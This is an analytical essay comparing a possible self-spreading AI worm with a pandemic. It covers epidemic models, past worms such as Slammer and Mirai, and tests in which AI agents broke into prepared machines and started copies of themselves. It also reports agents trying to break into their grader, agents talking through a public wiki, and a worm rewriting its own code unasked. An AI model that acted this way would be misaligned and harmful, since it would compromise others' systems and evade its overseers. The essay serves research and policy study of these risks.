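Johansmeyer counts an event as a cyber catastrophe if it hit many victims and cost at least $800 million. In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, he estimates that all such events from 1998 to 2024 cost a total of $326.4 billion, adjusted for inflation, or an average of $13.1 billion each. The four most recent, including the CrowdStrike outage, cost a total of between $5.7 billion and $10 billion, depending on which of his figures are used. In an earlier article, he suggested that the "big one" had "probably already come and gone".

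A single event of the size Amodei has in mind could therefore cost as much as everything on Johansmeyer's list. That should make people cautious about Amodei's number, but the list is a weak basis for a forecast. It contains about 25 events, none of them an AI worm. It also reflects what attackers wanted to do. Thomas Dullien, another of the experts Handler consulted, thought very fast worms had disappeared "for lack of attacker interest, not excess of defender competence". If he was right, past losses understate what was possible.

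Johansmeyer (2025) warns in *Bad decisions have consequences* that restoring systems relies on insurance capital, which a run of natural disasters could use up. Even so, good backups can turn a permanent loss into a delay, whereas nothing a health ministry bought in 2019 could have brought back people who died of COVID-19. A government that took this difference seriously would fund disconnected backups well before planning a general shutdown.

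Software companies can produce patches faster than drug companies can produce vaccines, but patches can still be slow to reach the systems that need them. The first Covid vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was a record. A software company that understands a flaw can sometimes write and release a patch within hours. But Ortutay notes that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software and build defences. A government would therefore face much the same distribution problem as it did with vaccines.

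Networks can also be divided more completely than populations can. Beau Woods, a security specialist in Handler's group, considered isolation very effective at stopping spread. Dullien was less comfortable, because computers have no real equivalent of distance. A machine in Wisconsin can infect one in Wuhan, but people can't infect each other at that distance unless one of them travels. Dullien thought bandwidth was the only limit on a fast worm's R0, so lowering R0 enough might mean "everything needs to grind to a halt". This difference changes policy. In 2020 an island could still gain weeks by closing its airports after hearing of the outbreak. On a network, the divisions have to be in place before the outbreak, and somebody must already know which connections a hospital can do without.

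The most important difference for policy may be that a worm would rarely kill anyone directly. *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, an older essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, said that nobody had ever died from a cyberattack, but this is no longer true. King's College Hospital in London said in 2025 that a long wait for a blood test, during the previous year's attack on its laboratory supplier, had contributed to a patient's death. The harm came from the loss of a service, and a deliberate shutdown causes the same kind of harm. Staying at home in 2020 kept people from a virus that could kill them, whereas cutting off a hospital's network might protect its computers but endanger its patients. A government that copied the lockdowns without working out what depended on each network could therefore cause deaths.

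Jason Healey of Columbia University doubted that the public would accept restrictions as strict as those in public health law for the sake of computers. He told Handler that people faced with a disease "fear for their lives, not their hard drives".

### An infection that can plan

All these differences except the lack of distance make the pandemic comparison look too alarming. The opposite objection is that the comparison is too mild, because a pathogen does not plan or react to its opponents. An AI system could search for a gap in a quarantine instead of meeting one by chance, as a virus does.

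In 2020, adapting a worm still seemed to require a person. Healey noted that worm writers sometimes change the code to defeat defenders, and called this "directed evolution". Woodcock doubted that computer viruses could evolve dangerously fast on their own, because testing enough random mutations would take immense computing power. Much of Woodcock's argument doesn't apply to an AI worm, because it doesn't rely on random mutation. But it still needs computing power to work out each change, so the limit Lee described applies here too.

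The Hugging Face agents tried to break into the system that was grading them, which gives some indication of how a threat that reacts might behave. The closest equivalent in medicine would be a virus that altered its own test results. Health officials have never had to plan for that, and it would disrupt several things they rely on.

Epidemiologists could estimate in 2020 what closing schools would do because the virus had no way to respond to the closure. If an AI system can adapt to a countermeasure, success one week is weaker evidence that the measure will work the next. It would also be harder to tell when an AI outbreak had ended. The World Health Organization normally declares an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a case, which is twice the longest usual incubation period. Software has no such biological limit, so six weeks without a detected case would be weaker evidence that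 the outbreak was over. A pandemic plan works best when everyone has read it, and Shostack and Dykstra want the public to understand what is happening in a cyber emergency too, but an AI system with internet access may be able to read whatever governments publish.

But defenders also gain something when their opponent can plan. A decoy can't fool a virus, but it can fool an agent that bases its decisions on what it finds. Agents that coordinate also have to communicate. In another of the incidents OpenAI disclosed, its agents had used a public wiki as a message board, where anyone could have read what they wrote. Sharp is unsure that AI agents will ever have "any volition or malicious designs of their own", but an agent can respond to an opponent without either, as a chess program does.

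This difference matters more than most of the differences that favour the sceptics. It supports the comparison's general advice to act early but undermines much of the detailed advice, because most of what epidemiologists learned from Covid depends on the virus not learning from the measures used against it.

### Who gains from the warning

People have long used frightening images to describe computer security, often for a purpose. Betz and Stevens (2013), in *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security*, observed that comparisons with Pearl Harbor or the attacks of 11 September 2001 added urgency to calls for action. Some comparisons also brought in money or authority. Air forces described cyberspace as a place where one could "fly, fight, and win", and fairly often argued that they should be in charge of it. In a lecture at Gresham College in London, Baines (2023) said she had compared government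 statements about cyber threats with antivirus companies' advertising and scam emails. She was surprised that all three used similar techniques, including exaggerated scale, a sense of emergency and baffling jargon.

Vighi, who proposes "preparedness" as the word of the year, argues more broadly that warnings such as Neil Lawrence's get people used to a coming shock, so that when it arrives they "mistake the warnings for understanding". In his view, experts name a threat and offer a technical remedy, and nobody asks about the economic conditions that produced it. Those conditions include an AI boom built on debt and inflated share prices. He argues that expecting a digital pandemic supports this bubble by boosting the cybersecurity industry, although a real one would expose it.

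Some of this is plausible, since security companies do profit from fear, and a government that prepares only for failures may never ask why so many services depend on so few suppliers. But Vighi's account fits both an attack and the absence of one, so neither could count against it. He also doesn't think the danger is imaginary. He writes that Lawrence is right and that cyberthreats are "poised to become the new Covid". In *One Coincidence Too Many?*, written during the outages of November 2026, he called the technical explanation for them "in many ways, irrelevant". It may be irrelevant to an essay about political mood, but anyone deciding whether to disconnect a network needs it, because a failed telephone link and a worm require different responses.

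A speaker's motive affects how much a warning counts as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real and then hears a company head warn of it. If company heads give such warnings 80% of the time when a danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, the chance should rise to about 31%. If they have so much to gain that they would warn equally often in both cases, the chance should stay at 10%. Showing that someone has a motive can therefore cancel the effect of the warning, but lowering the chance below 10% would take evidence about the danger itself.

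The same reasoning makes the sceptics quoted by Axios more credible. Dhamani, Lee and Notch all work for organisations that sell security products, services or training. A panic about AI swarms should increase those organisations' sales, but all three argued against panic. Madduluri and Nelson have a similar interest, and what they said was consistent with it.

A record of past warnings is better evidence than a motive because people can check it. Sharp points out that in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2, an early text generator, was too dangerous to release. OpenAI published the full model later that year and no disaster followed. This is a fair reason to doubt their judgement at the time, but it is weak evidence about systems that can now break into a company's servers. Sharp also calls the fears of AI leaders unfalsifiable. Amodei's warning does include dates, but a year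 without a disaster would not refute a claim about what a swarm could do.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but criticizes his proposed remedy. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared, and Karpf remarks that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. His criticism doesn't depend on the botnet being unlikely, and who writes the rules matters even more if the danger is as great as Amodei fears.

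Karpf's main example is the plan to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept them only because the government requires it. He expects voluntary evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators paid a fifth of that, working beside equally skilled people, would eventually apply to join them, and that evaluators paid the full amount would depend on the industry for their income.

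Amodei had called on governments to require other companies to accept evaluators, and he followed this in November with principles for legislation. Karpf had already written that Amodei consistently asks for regulation, but only the kind that gives Anthropic an advantage. Karpf would rather see the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. A law could address his point about banks by making the evaluators compulsory, but it would still have to settle who pays them.

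## How fast a worm spreads compared with a disease

Both sides of the dispute usually assume that a worm would spread much faster than a disease. Measurements of past worms support this for the first minutes or hours of an outbreak. After that the comparison is harder, because a worm can run out of vulnerable machines long before a new disease runs out of people to infect.

### The standard model

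Epidemiologists still start from a model that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. It divides a population of N people into three groups: S are susceptible, I are infected, and R have recovered and cannot catch the disease again. Three equations describe how the groups change over time:

dS/dt = −β × S × I / N

dI/dt = β × S × I / N − μ × I

dR/dt = μ × I

The infection rate β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. As the outbreak goes on, some contacts are with people who have already caught the disease, so the equations multiply β by S/N, the share of people still susceptible. The recovery rate μ is the share of infected people who recover each day, so an infection lasts 1/μ days on average.

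The number of infected people rises as long as β × S/N is greater than μ, where S/N is the share of people still susceptible. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so the condition is that β/μ is greater than one. That ratio is R0, the number of people an infected person infects at a rate of β a day for 1/μ days. The herd immunity threshold of 1 − 1/R0 follows from the same condition, since immunity lowers S/N. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) derives the same conditions for malicious software.

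For a disease with an R0 of 2.5, the herd immunity threshold is 60%. *Bending the Curve* (Flowerday, Lipskiy and colleagues, 2026) uses measles as a benchmark for a highly contagious disease. Measles has an R0 of 12 to 18, so its threshold is 92% to 94%. The World Economic Forum's website has published an R0 of 27 for cyberattacks, which gives a threshold of about 96%. In a population of a million machines, 37,000 could then stay unpatched, compared with 400,000 at an R0 of 2.5.

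How fast the outbreak grows depends on the difference between the two rates. Early on, the number of infected people doubles every ln 2 / (β − μ) days. With β at 0.5 and μ at 0.2, R0 is 2.5 and the doubling time is 2.3 days.

### Slow viruses

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied models of this kind to computer viruses in 1991. According to the survey *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), they placed the computers on a random network with one-way links, so one machine could infect another that could not infect it back. One-way links suit software because people often copy it from a source that never copies anything from them.

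IBM researchers also recorded virus incidents for six years among several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies. *Computer Viruses: A Global Perspective* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reports that fewer than a tenth of the thousands of known viruses had turned up in a real incident, and that ten of them caused two thirds of all incidents in the latest year. Even the most common viruses had taken months or years to spread and had reached only a small percentage of computers. The paper states that "almost nothing at all about viruses" was growing exponentially.

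The basic model doesn't predict this. In the IBM researchers' version, a cleaned machine could catch the virus again, so infections should rise until new ones balance cleanups. If every machine is equally likely to infect any other, infections level off when a share 1 − 1/R0 of machines is infected. A virus that spreads five times as fast as people remove it should therefore settle at 80% of all machines, but no virus came close to that. Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) offered two explanations. Many viruses were below the epidemic threshold, and the others spread slowly because people exchanged software locally. Someone who swaps floppy disks with the same six colleagues can't pass a virus to anyone new once all six have it.

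The IBM data also show that case counts can rise because more people are checking for infections. Early in 1992, news reports predicted that a virus called Michelangelo would wipe hundreds of thousands or even millions of computers on 6 March. In the two weeks before that date, reports of infections of all kinds rose to record levels because frightened owners were checking their machines, though the viruses were not spreading any faster. An older virus, Stoned, turned up about three times as often as Michelangelo. Similarly, Covid case counts rose in 2020 partly because laboratories were doing more tests.

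### Slammer

Viruses on floppy disks spread slowly because people had to exchange the disks, but worms could spread over the internet without that step. The fastest worm on record, Slammer (also called Sapphire), appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It infected computers running a Microsoft database program through a flaw that Microsoft had patched about six months earlier.

In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) used records of traffic sent to blocks of unused internet addresses. They estimated the worm's activity across the whole internet from its attempts to reach those addresses, so they didn't have to rely on reports from the owners of infected machines. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second.

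Ten doublings multiply the number of infections by 1,024. They take 85 seconds at Slammer's initial rate and 30 days at the three-day doubling time that Davis reported for Covid-19 in New York, so Slammer was about 30,000 times as fast. At that initial rate, Slammer would grow from one infected machine to about 65,000 in 16 doublings, which take a little over two minutes.

The initial rate did not last that long. After about three minutes, the worm's copies were generating more traffic than parts of the network could carry, which slowed its spread. Even so, it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 computers, within ten minutes. Many network operators were blocking its traffic within the hour, which relieved the congestion but prevented almost no infections. Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone knocked out cash machines and led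 to cancelled flights.

| Outbreak | Early doubling time | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Blaster, 2003 | 9 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Code Red, 2001 | 37 minutes | about 6 hours |
| Mirai, 2016 | 75 minutes | 12.5 hours |
| Covid-19 in New York, 2020 | 3 days | 30 days |

Every worm in the table is much faster than Covid, but the fastest is more than 500 times as fast as the slowest. "Machine speed" could therefore mean that a government has anywhere from two minutes to most of a day to react.

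### Mirai and WannaCry

Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and home routers, and its operators used them as a botnet. Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed it for seven months from August 2016 in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. It had infected 64,500 devices after 20 hours; Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* gives more than 65,000 by the end of the first day. The botnet's size was then between 200,000 and 300,000 devices before it peaked briefly at about 600,000 in late November. By the end of February, it had fallen to roughly 100,000.

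Mirai's 75-minute doubling time looks like an average over its first 20 hours, since growth from a single device to 64,500 takes 16 doublings, and 20 hours divided by 16 is 75 minutes. But growth was very uneven. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 834 infected devices within the first minute and 11,000 within ten, so the botnet doubled about every two and a half minutes between those counts. It then doubled about every eight hours until the twentieth hour. Mirai's figure is therefore not really comparable with Slammer's, which describes only the first minute.

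Over the seven months, the researchers saw Mirai traffic from 55.4 million internet addresses, about 90 times the botnet's size at its peak. Internet providers regularly give home devices new addresses, so one camera can appear many times, and counting each address as an infection would have greatly overstated the number of infections. To avoid this, the researchers counted only the devices that were active at the start of each hour.

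WannaCry, which broke out on 12 May 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries. This total isn't enough to calculate a doubling time, especially since defenders cut the outbreak short. Chernikova and colleagues studied the worm on an isolated network of 51 virtual machines, all running a vulnerable version of Windows. They used 15 runs, which varied in how active the worm was. It infected only 14% to 29% of the machines it contacted, and the researchers thought some of the others might have been immune after all.

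They then compared several epidemic models with the data. The standard one fitted poorly because infected machines often paused before trying to infect others. A model with an extra "dormant" state fitted best in 14 of the 15 runs. The extra state doesn't change R0, which is still β/μ, because a machine that pauses can infect just as many others later. But it slows the outbreak, so two worms with the same infection and recovery rates, and therefore the same R0, can spread at different speeds.

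### Two figures that do not hold up

In his article for the World Economic Forum's website, Davis put the R0 of cyberattacks at "27 and above" and wrote that Slammer infected 10.8 million devices in 24 hours. Both figures make cyberattacks look far worse than Covid.

Davis's figure of 10.8 million infections is wrong. Slammer had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, so it could not have gone on to infect over a hundred times as many. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, and stresses that this is a minimum because the monitors could not detect every infected machine. *Slammer* (2023), a retrospective by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, puts the total at about 75,000, roughly all the vulnerable systems on the internet. Security companies made higher estimates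 at the time, but Davis's figure is 43 times the highest of them. InternetNews' *Internet recovering from Slammer attack* reported F-Secure's estimate of up to 200,000 infections, and *"Slammer" worm chokes the internet* (Knight, 2003) reported McAfee's estimate of 250,000.

The figure of 10.8 million probably comes from multiplying 75,000 by 144, the number of ten-minute periods in a day. This assumes that the worm would infect another 75,000 machines every ten minutes and never run out of machines to infect. Extending the early doubling for just ten minutes gives an even less plausible figure, more than a billion trillion machines. A short burst of growth is a poor basis for a forecast unless one knows how many vulnerable machines are left.

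The R0 of 27 is harder to check because Davis names no study for it. No single R0 can apply to all cyberattacks, since it depends on how long machines stay infected as well as on how fast the program spreads. Moore and colleagues give no R0 for Slammer, but they estimated that each copy at first infected about seven machines a minute. In the equations above, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds corresponds to a slightly lower rate, about five a minute. If a machine stayed infected for an hour, R0 would be about 300 to 420, ignoring congestion. It would be 27 only if owners cleaned their machines within about four to six minutes.

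By the same arithmetic, bringing Slammer's R0 below one without more patching would have required removing each infection within 9 to 12 seconds on average. No human team could do that, and Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms had to be automatic. An R0 of 27 might be right for some particular attack, but the 96% threshold that follows from it is only an illustration, not a patching target that a government could adopt.

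Davis also imagines a flaw in an app with two billion users and suggests that a virus with a reproduction rate of 20 might infect a billion devices in five days. At that rate, reaching a billion takes about seven rounds of infection, so each round would have to last about 17 hours. Davis doesn't explain why it would take that long. If each round took a week, the virus would need seven weeks.

### Uneven networks

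The standard model assumes even mixing, but real networks have hubs, a few points with enormous numbers of connections. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) showed how much hubs can affect spread. In a scale-free network, the share of points with k connections falls off only as a power of k, so very well-connected points are rare but never negligible.

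In records of 814 computer viruses between 1996 and 2000, typical strains survived for six to fourteen months, always at a low level, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks of a virus's appearance. This is puzzling because, in the standard model, an infection above the epidemic threshold should become common and one below it should disappear quickly. For so many viruses to stay rare but alive, each would have to sit almost exactly on the threshold, which is hard to believe.

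They found that the threshold disappears on a very large scale-free network. Hubs catch the infection easily, pass it to many others and catch it again after being cleaned, so even a weakly infectious virus can survive, though it remains rare. In their example, the infected share of the network is about 2 × e^(−1/(3λ)), where λ is the rate of infection along one connection divided by the rate of cure. This is about 7% when λ is 0.1 and 0.25% when λ is 0.05, so halving the rate of spread would make the virus nearly thirty times rarer but would not eliminate it.

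The result depends on reinfection. In eWeek's *Under the Microscope*, Alun Lloyd, who studied the same problem with the ecologist Robert May, objected that people do not usually catch a virus again after recovering, while the machines in this model can. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* lists later work in which some scale-free networks have a threshold, depending on which points connect to which. In one study it cites, immunising 20% of the hubs in a growing network was enough to prevent infection. Cohen had suggested something similar in 1984, when he found that a few "social" users did most of the sharing.

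Hubs matter most for programs that spread along existing contacts, as email viruses do. Slammer tried internet addresses at random, so it mattered little which computers normally communicated with each other, and the simple model fitted its early growth extremely well. A worm like this can fit the textbook model better than a real disease does, because people don't meet others at random from all over the world.

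Networks inside companies do have hubs. Flowerday and colleagues point to the systems that check everybody's login or distribute software to every machine, which can act as superspreaders. They attribute some of the differences between WannaCry's victims to how the victims' networks were built. Organisations that had divided their networks and patched quickly saw a contained cluster of infections, while those with undivided networks and late patches saw a sharp spike, so no single R0 describes both.

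### Shared flaws

In a new pandemic, N is close to the number of people alive. For a worm, N is the number of reachable machines with the right flaw, which may be tiny compared with the internet. A worm's speed is therefore a poor guide to how many machines it will infect. Slammer was about a hundred times faster overall than Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes, but Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines, nearly five times the number recorded for Slammer. Conficker was slower than both and may have infected as many as ten million.

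The speed also depends on how many machines are vulnerable. Slammer searched at random, so each copy would have found victims less often if fewer machines had been vulnerable. If owners had patched half of the vulnerable servers beforehand, β would have been half as large and the doubling time roughly twice as long. Patching can therefore slow an outbreak even when coverage falls well short of the threshold.

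Millions of machines may share a flaw in common software. Security specialists call it a software monoculture when many machines run the same software. Its counterpart in biology is low genetic diversity, which lets one disease kill most of a crop or herd. Irish farmers in the 1840s grew potatoes that were nearly all genetically identical, and a single blight destroyed most of them.

Infected machines also tend to have similar neighbours. *Hybrid Epidemics* (2014), a study of Conficker's outbreak, counted 430,135 infected machines in 92,267 local networks, an average of nearly five in each. Computers that an office buys together are likely to have the same flaw, so the worm spread more easily once it had got inside. Similarly, Antonakakis and colleagues found that Mirai's victims reflected the market shares and design decisions of a handful of electronics manufacturers. Brazil, Colombia and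 Vietnam together had 41.5% of Mirai infections.

One advantage of a monoculture is that a single repair works on every machine. A change in computer design can also eliminate a virus unintentionally. Brain, one of the first PC viruses, spread when people started their computers from an infected floppy disk. Manufacturers then moved to hard disks, which Brain did not infect, and the IBM researchers saw it only once in their sample after 1990. They concluded that such changes had influenced which viruses were common worldwide more than antivirus software had.

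### Programs that change

R0 describes a particular pathogen in a particular population. Epidemiologists can often treat it as fixed for a while, because measles spreads in April much as it did in March. With software it can change quickly, as it did with Mirai in 2016. The original version got in mainly by trying common default passwords. On 26 November, Antonakakis and colleagues began to see a variant that could also enter through a flaw in home routers. Infections rose to a peak of about 600,000, and internet providers that had hardly appeared in the data before, many of them European, now had large numbers of infected customers. Deutsche Telekom soon patched its routers, and within two weeks infections at those providers had fallen again. An R0 calculated in October would not have predicted any of this, because most of those routers were not susceptible to the October version.

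A person had to write that variant. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the Toronto prototype as a worm that tailors its approach to each machine, so a worm of that kind could change at any step. In the equations, β then differs from one machine to the next and may shift during the outbreak, and S no longer counts a fixed set of machines. The protected share can be no higher than the coverage of any single patch, and will often be lower, because a protected machine has to withstand everything the worm might try.

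Adapting to each machine could give a program more possible victims but lower the rate at which each copy reaches them, so its R0 would not necessarily be higher. Working out an approach for every machine takes longer than sending them all the same few hundred bytes, as Slammer did, and many attempts may fail. Only measurements can show which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between networks.

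During an outbreak, responders would do better to estimate the effective reproduction number, Re, which is the average number of new infections each case causes under current conditions, including any protection already in place. Flowerday and colleagues recommend using R0 and Re only as rough guides to whether an outbreak is growing, and continually updating them from simple counts such as newly compromised machines per hour. If a program can change its approach, even a low Re reflects only the approaches it has tried so far.

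## What self-spreading AI has done in tests

To spread by itself, an AI system has to get into another computer and start a working copy of itself there. Researchers tested the copying step first, and by June 2026 they had tested both steps together on a network of 33 machines. In every experiment, the researchers had prepared the target machines.

### Copying without breaking in

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that AI systems had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. The claim attracted attention because statements on AI safety often list self-replication among the few things no system should be able to do. The researchers had tested two open-weight models with about 70 billion parameters each, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Llama started a running copy of itself in 50% of trials, and Qwen did so in 90%.

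*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, an online critique, answered "Yes and no" when considering whether this was concerning. It found statistical gaps in the work and noted that neither model was among the most capable of its time. The copies ran on a separate filesystem (a different storage area), so the models did not have to break into anything. In March 2025, the Fudan group followed its first study with a larger one, in which 11 of 32 AI systems copied themselves. Guan and colleagues, who built the Toronto worm, accept that studies like these showed self-replication to be an emerging ability, but say that none tested whether an AI system could spread by breaking into a network of different machines.

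In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) introduced RepliBench, a benchmark that divides self-replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing a copy on a new machine and keeping it running. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many of the 86 tasks and were improving rapidly, but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

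A benchmark of this kind is better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. UK AISI reasoned that a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but a model that can do each of them might still fail at the whole process. Suppose replication takes ten steps and one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the process 35% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the process 82% of the time. Modest gains on each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in tests of the whole process.

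### Breaking in and installing a model

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole process of self-spreading in May 2026. An agent had to get into another computer, install an AI model there and start a working replica with the same instructions. The replica could then try to do the same to the next machine. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in one year. It also quotes the researchers as saying they believe this was "the first documented instance of AI self-replication via hacking".

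Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, achieved the 81%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 achieved 33%. Both are closed models whose weights stay on their developers' servers, so in the test they installed Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, rather than copies of themselves. Their scores therefore measure how well they could break in and set up another company's model. When Qwen models attempted the same task, a version with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts, and a newer version with only 27 billion succeeded in 33%.

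This matters for the comparison with epidemics because the installed model has to carry out the next infection. If Claude makes the first jump, with an 81% chance of success, and Qwen makes the rest, with perhaps a 33% chance each, a chain of five jumps with no retries would succeed about 1% of the time. If Claude could install itself and make all five jumps, the chain would succeed 35% of the time.

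But a low success rate wouldn't necessarily stop an outbreak, because a copy that fails on one machine can try another. A copy that succeeds a third of the time has to try more than three vulnerable machines to produce more than one new copy on average. At a success rate of 81%, two machines would be enough. The number of vulnerable machines within reach could therefore matter more than the difference between the models, but Palisade didn't design its experiment to measure that number.

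Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* stresses that the machines in the test were deliberately made vulnerable. Experts told the site that they worried less about an out-of-control AI than about criminals using agents to automate known attacks. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares test environments like these to soft jelly. Such weak targets are a good reason not to expect an 81% success rate against a well-run company, but they do less to explain the rise from 6%, which suggests that the agents improved a great deal.

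### A worm on a network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues wanted to know whether a worm could work out its own approach to each machine and still copy itself. Much of the public debate had concerned the largest commercial models, so they also wanted to know whether a small open-weight model would be enough. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers) to resemble a company's servers, office computers and small connected devices, and planted at least one known weakness in each.

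The worm started on one computer, with no information about the network's weaknesses or layout. It then ran for seven days without human help. The researchers repeated the experiment 15 times.

| Stage | Average per run | Share of the 33 machines | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worm correctly identified a weakness | 31.3 | 95% | |
| It gained full control | 23.1 | 70% | 73.8% |
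| It started a new copy | 20.4 | 61.8% | 88% |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm took control of 73.8% of the network, but their own counts give 70%. This small error comes from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, which gives the share of correctly identified weaknesses that the worm turned into full control. The 61.8% figure is more useful for comparison with an epidemic, because only a machine running a copy of the worm can attack others.

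Machines that the worm had compromised went on to compromise others, as the comparison with a disease requires. The longest chain of copies in a run averaged about five generations, and it reached seven in two of the 15 runs.

Individual attempts to gain control succeeded only 44% of the time, a lower rate than these totals suggest. In two thirds of the failures, the worm found the weakness and chose a suitable approach but made mistakes carrying it out. A computer that withstood one attempt was not necessarily safe, because another copy could try again later. Guan and colleagues attribute most of these mistakes to the limits of a small model published in 2025 and expect better models to make fewer.

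According to Guan and colleagues, the worm took about five days to reach half the network because it had to query its AI model hundreds of times for each target. Slammer had reached the same point within minutes. The test is the first real evidence that adapting to each machine can greatly slow a worm.

The number of infected machines also grew in a roughly straight line at first, by about three a day, before it levelled off. A program whose copies make more copies should spread faster over time. The network may have been too small for this, since the worm could infect the easiest machines early and leave later copies with the difficult ones. The runs provide no doubling time, and nobody can use them to predict how many machines a similar worm would reach in a month on a large network.

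The researchers could not rely on the worm's own records for any of these counts because it had several times rewritten parts of its code after a failed attempt, without being told to. They inspected the machines separately and counted only what both the inspections and the records supported. They also kept the worm's containment controls outside the simulated machines, where it could not reach them.

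### Why patching one flaw would not stop it

WannaCry depended on a fixed set of flaws, while the Toronto worm looked for whatever weaknesses each machine had. These included software flaws for which patches existed, as well as careless settings and reused passwords, which software updates don't fix.

For example, suppose there are 20 possible weaknesses and each machine has an independent 5% chance of having each one. A worm that can use only one weakness can infect 5% of machines, and none once that weakness is patched on every machine. A worm that can use all 20 can infect 64% of machines, and 62% after one of the weaknesses is patched on every machine.

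By the same calculation, the second worm could not spread either if owners fixed all 20 weaknesses. The prototype found no new flaws, so it would have had nothing to exploit on a network without known ones. The headline of Page's article, "You can't patch your way out of it", is therefore too strong if it means that patching is useless. In practice, though, few organisations come close to fixing every known weakness.

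Defenders may also have less time to respond. Guan and colleagues included three machines whose flaws became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could consult published advisories, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on those machines, or 61%. The WannaCry outbreak came months after the patch was released, and many owners still had not installed it. An adaptive worm that can use a flaw within days of its publication would find many more machines unprotected.

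### Whether the worm could supply its own model

In the main Toronto experiment, the researchers provided the computing power for every copy of the worm, so the experiment did not test whether an AI worm can find enough to keep going, a question many sceptics focus on. The worm did not have to set up a new copy of its AI model on a captured machine, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made it spread faster. In a separate experiment, the worm had to set up the model as well, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

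That is a fairly high success rate, and it weakens the claim that a worm could never carry its own model. But the researchers had designated five of the 33 machines, or about 15%, as capable of running one. If the share on a real network were 1%, a worm would have to take over more than 15 times as many machines, on average, to find each one that could run its model. The experiment shows that an AI worm can install its own model where suitable machines exist, but it did not measure how common they are outside the laboratory.

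### Anthropic's forecast for small devices

Four months later, Anthropic published experiments by Zhou and Freeman (2026), *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which tested whether small AI models could copy themselves among cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. If they could, many more machines could be infected, because an outbreak would not depend on the expensive hardware that most AI systems use.

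The researchers found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already complete many of the steps, but made mistakes when combining them. In one test of a single step, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in greatly simplified tests. The researchers had removed some security measures, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), and they did not show an AI spreading through commercial data centres.

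Palisade's 27-billion-parameter Qwen succeeded in a third of its attempts at what Zhou and Freeman thought small models could not yet do reliably. The results are compatible, because one success in three is not reliable and Palisade's Qwen ran on much more powerful machines than a television box. The Toronto worm also used a fairly small model, and the researchers had written a good deal of supporting software for it. How capable a small model appears in these tests depends heavily on its hardware and supporting software.

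Zhou and Freeman expected a replicator on cheap devices to be slow, "with a doubling time of days". If it doubled every three days, the figure Davis gave for Covid-19 in New York, one infected device would become a million in about 60 days, assuming the doubling continued at that rate and nobody cleaned any devices. The speed of such an outbreak would be closer to that of a disease than to that of Slammer.

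The doubling time is an estimate, though, and no experiment has yet measured one for an AI worm on a large network. The Korea Times adds that some parts of the process could take days on low-powered hardware, and that the network would keep growing only if compromised devices infected enough others, which a doubling time of days already assumes.

If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's test performance by the end of 2026. They add that small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after that. A small model could fulfil the forecast by completing the simplified tests, so the absence of any spread on the internet by then would not refute it. Checking the forecast would require running the same tests on the latest small models.

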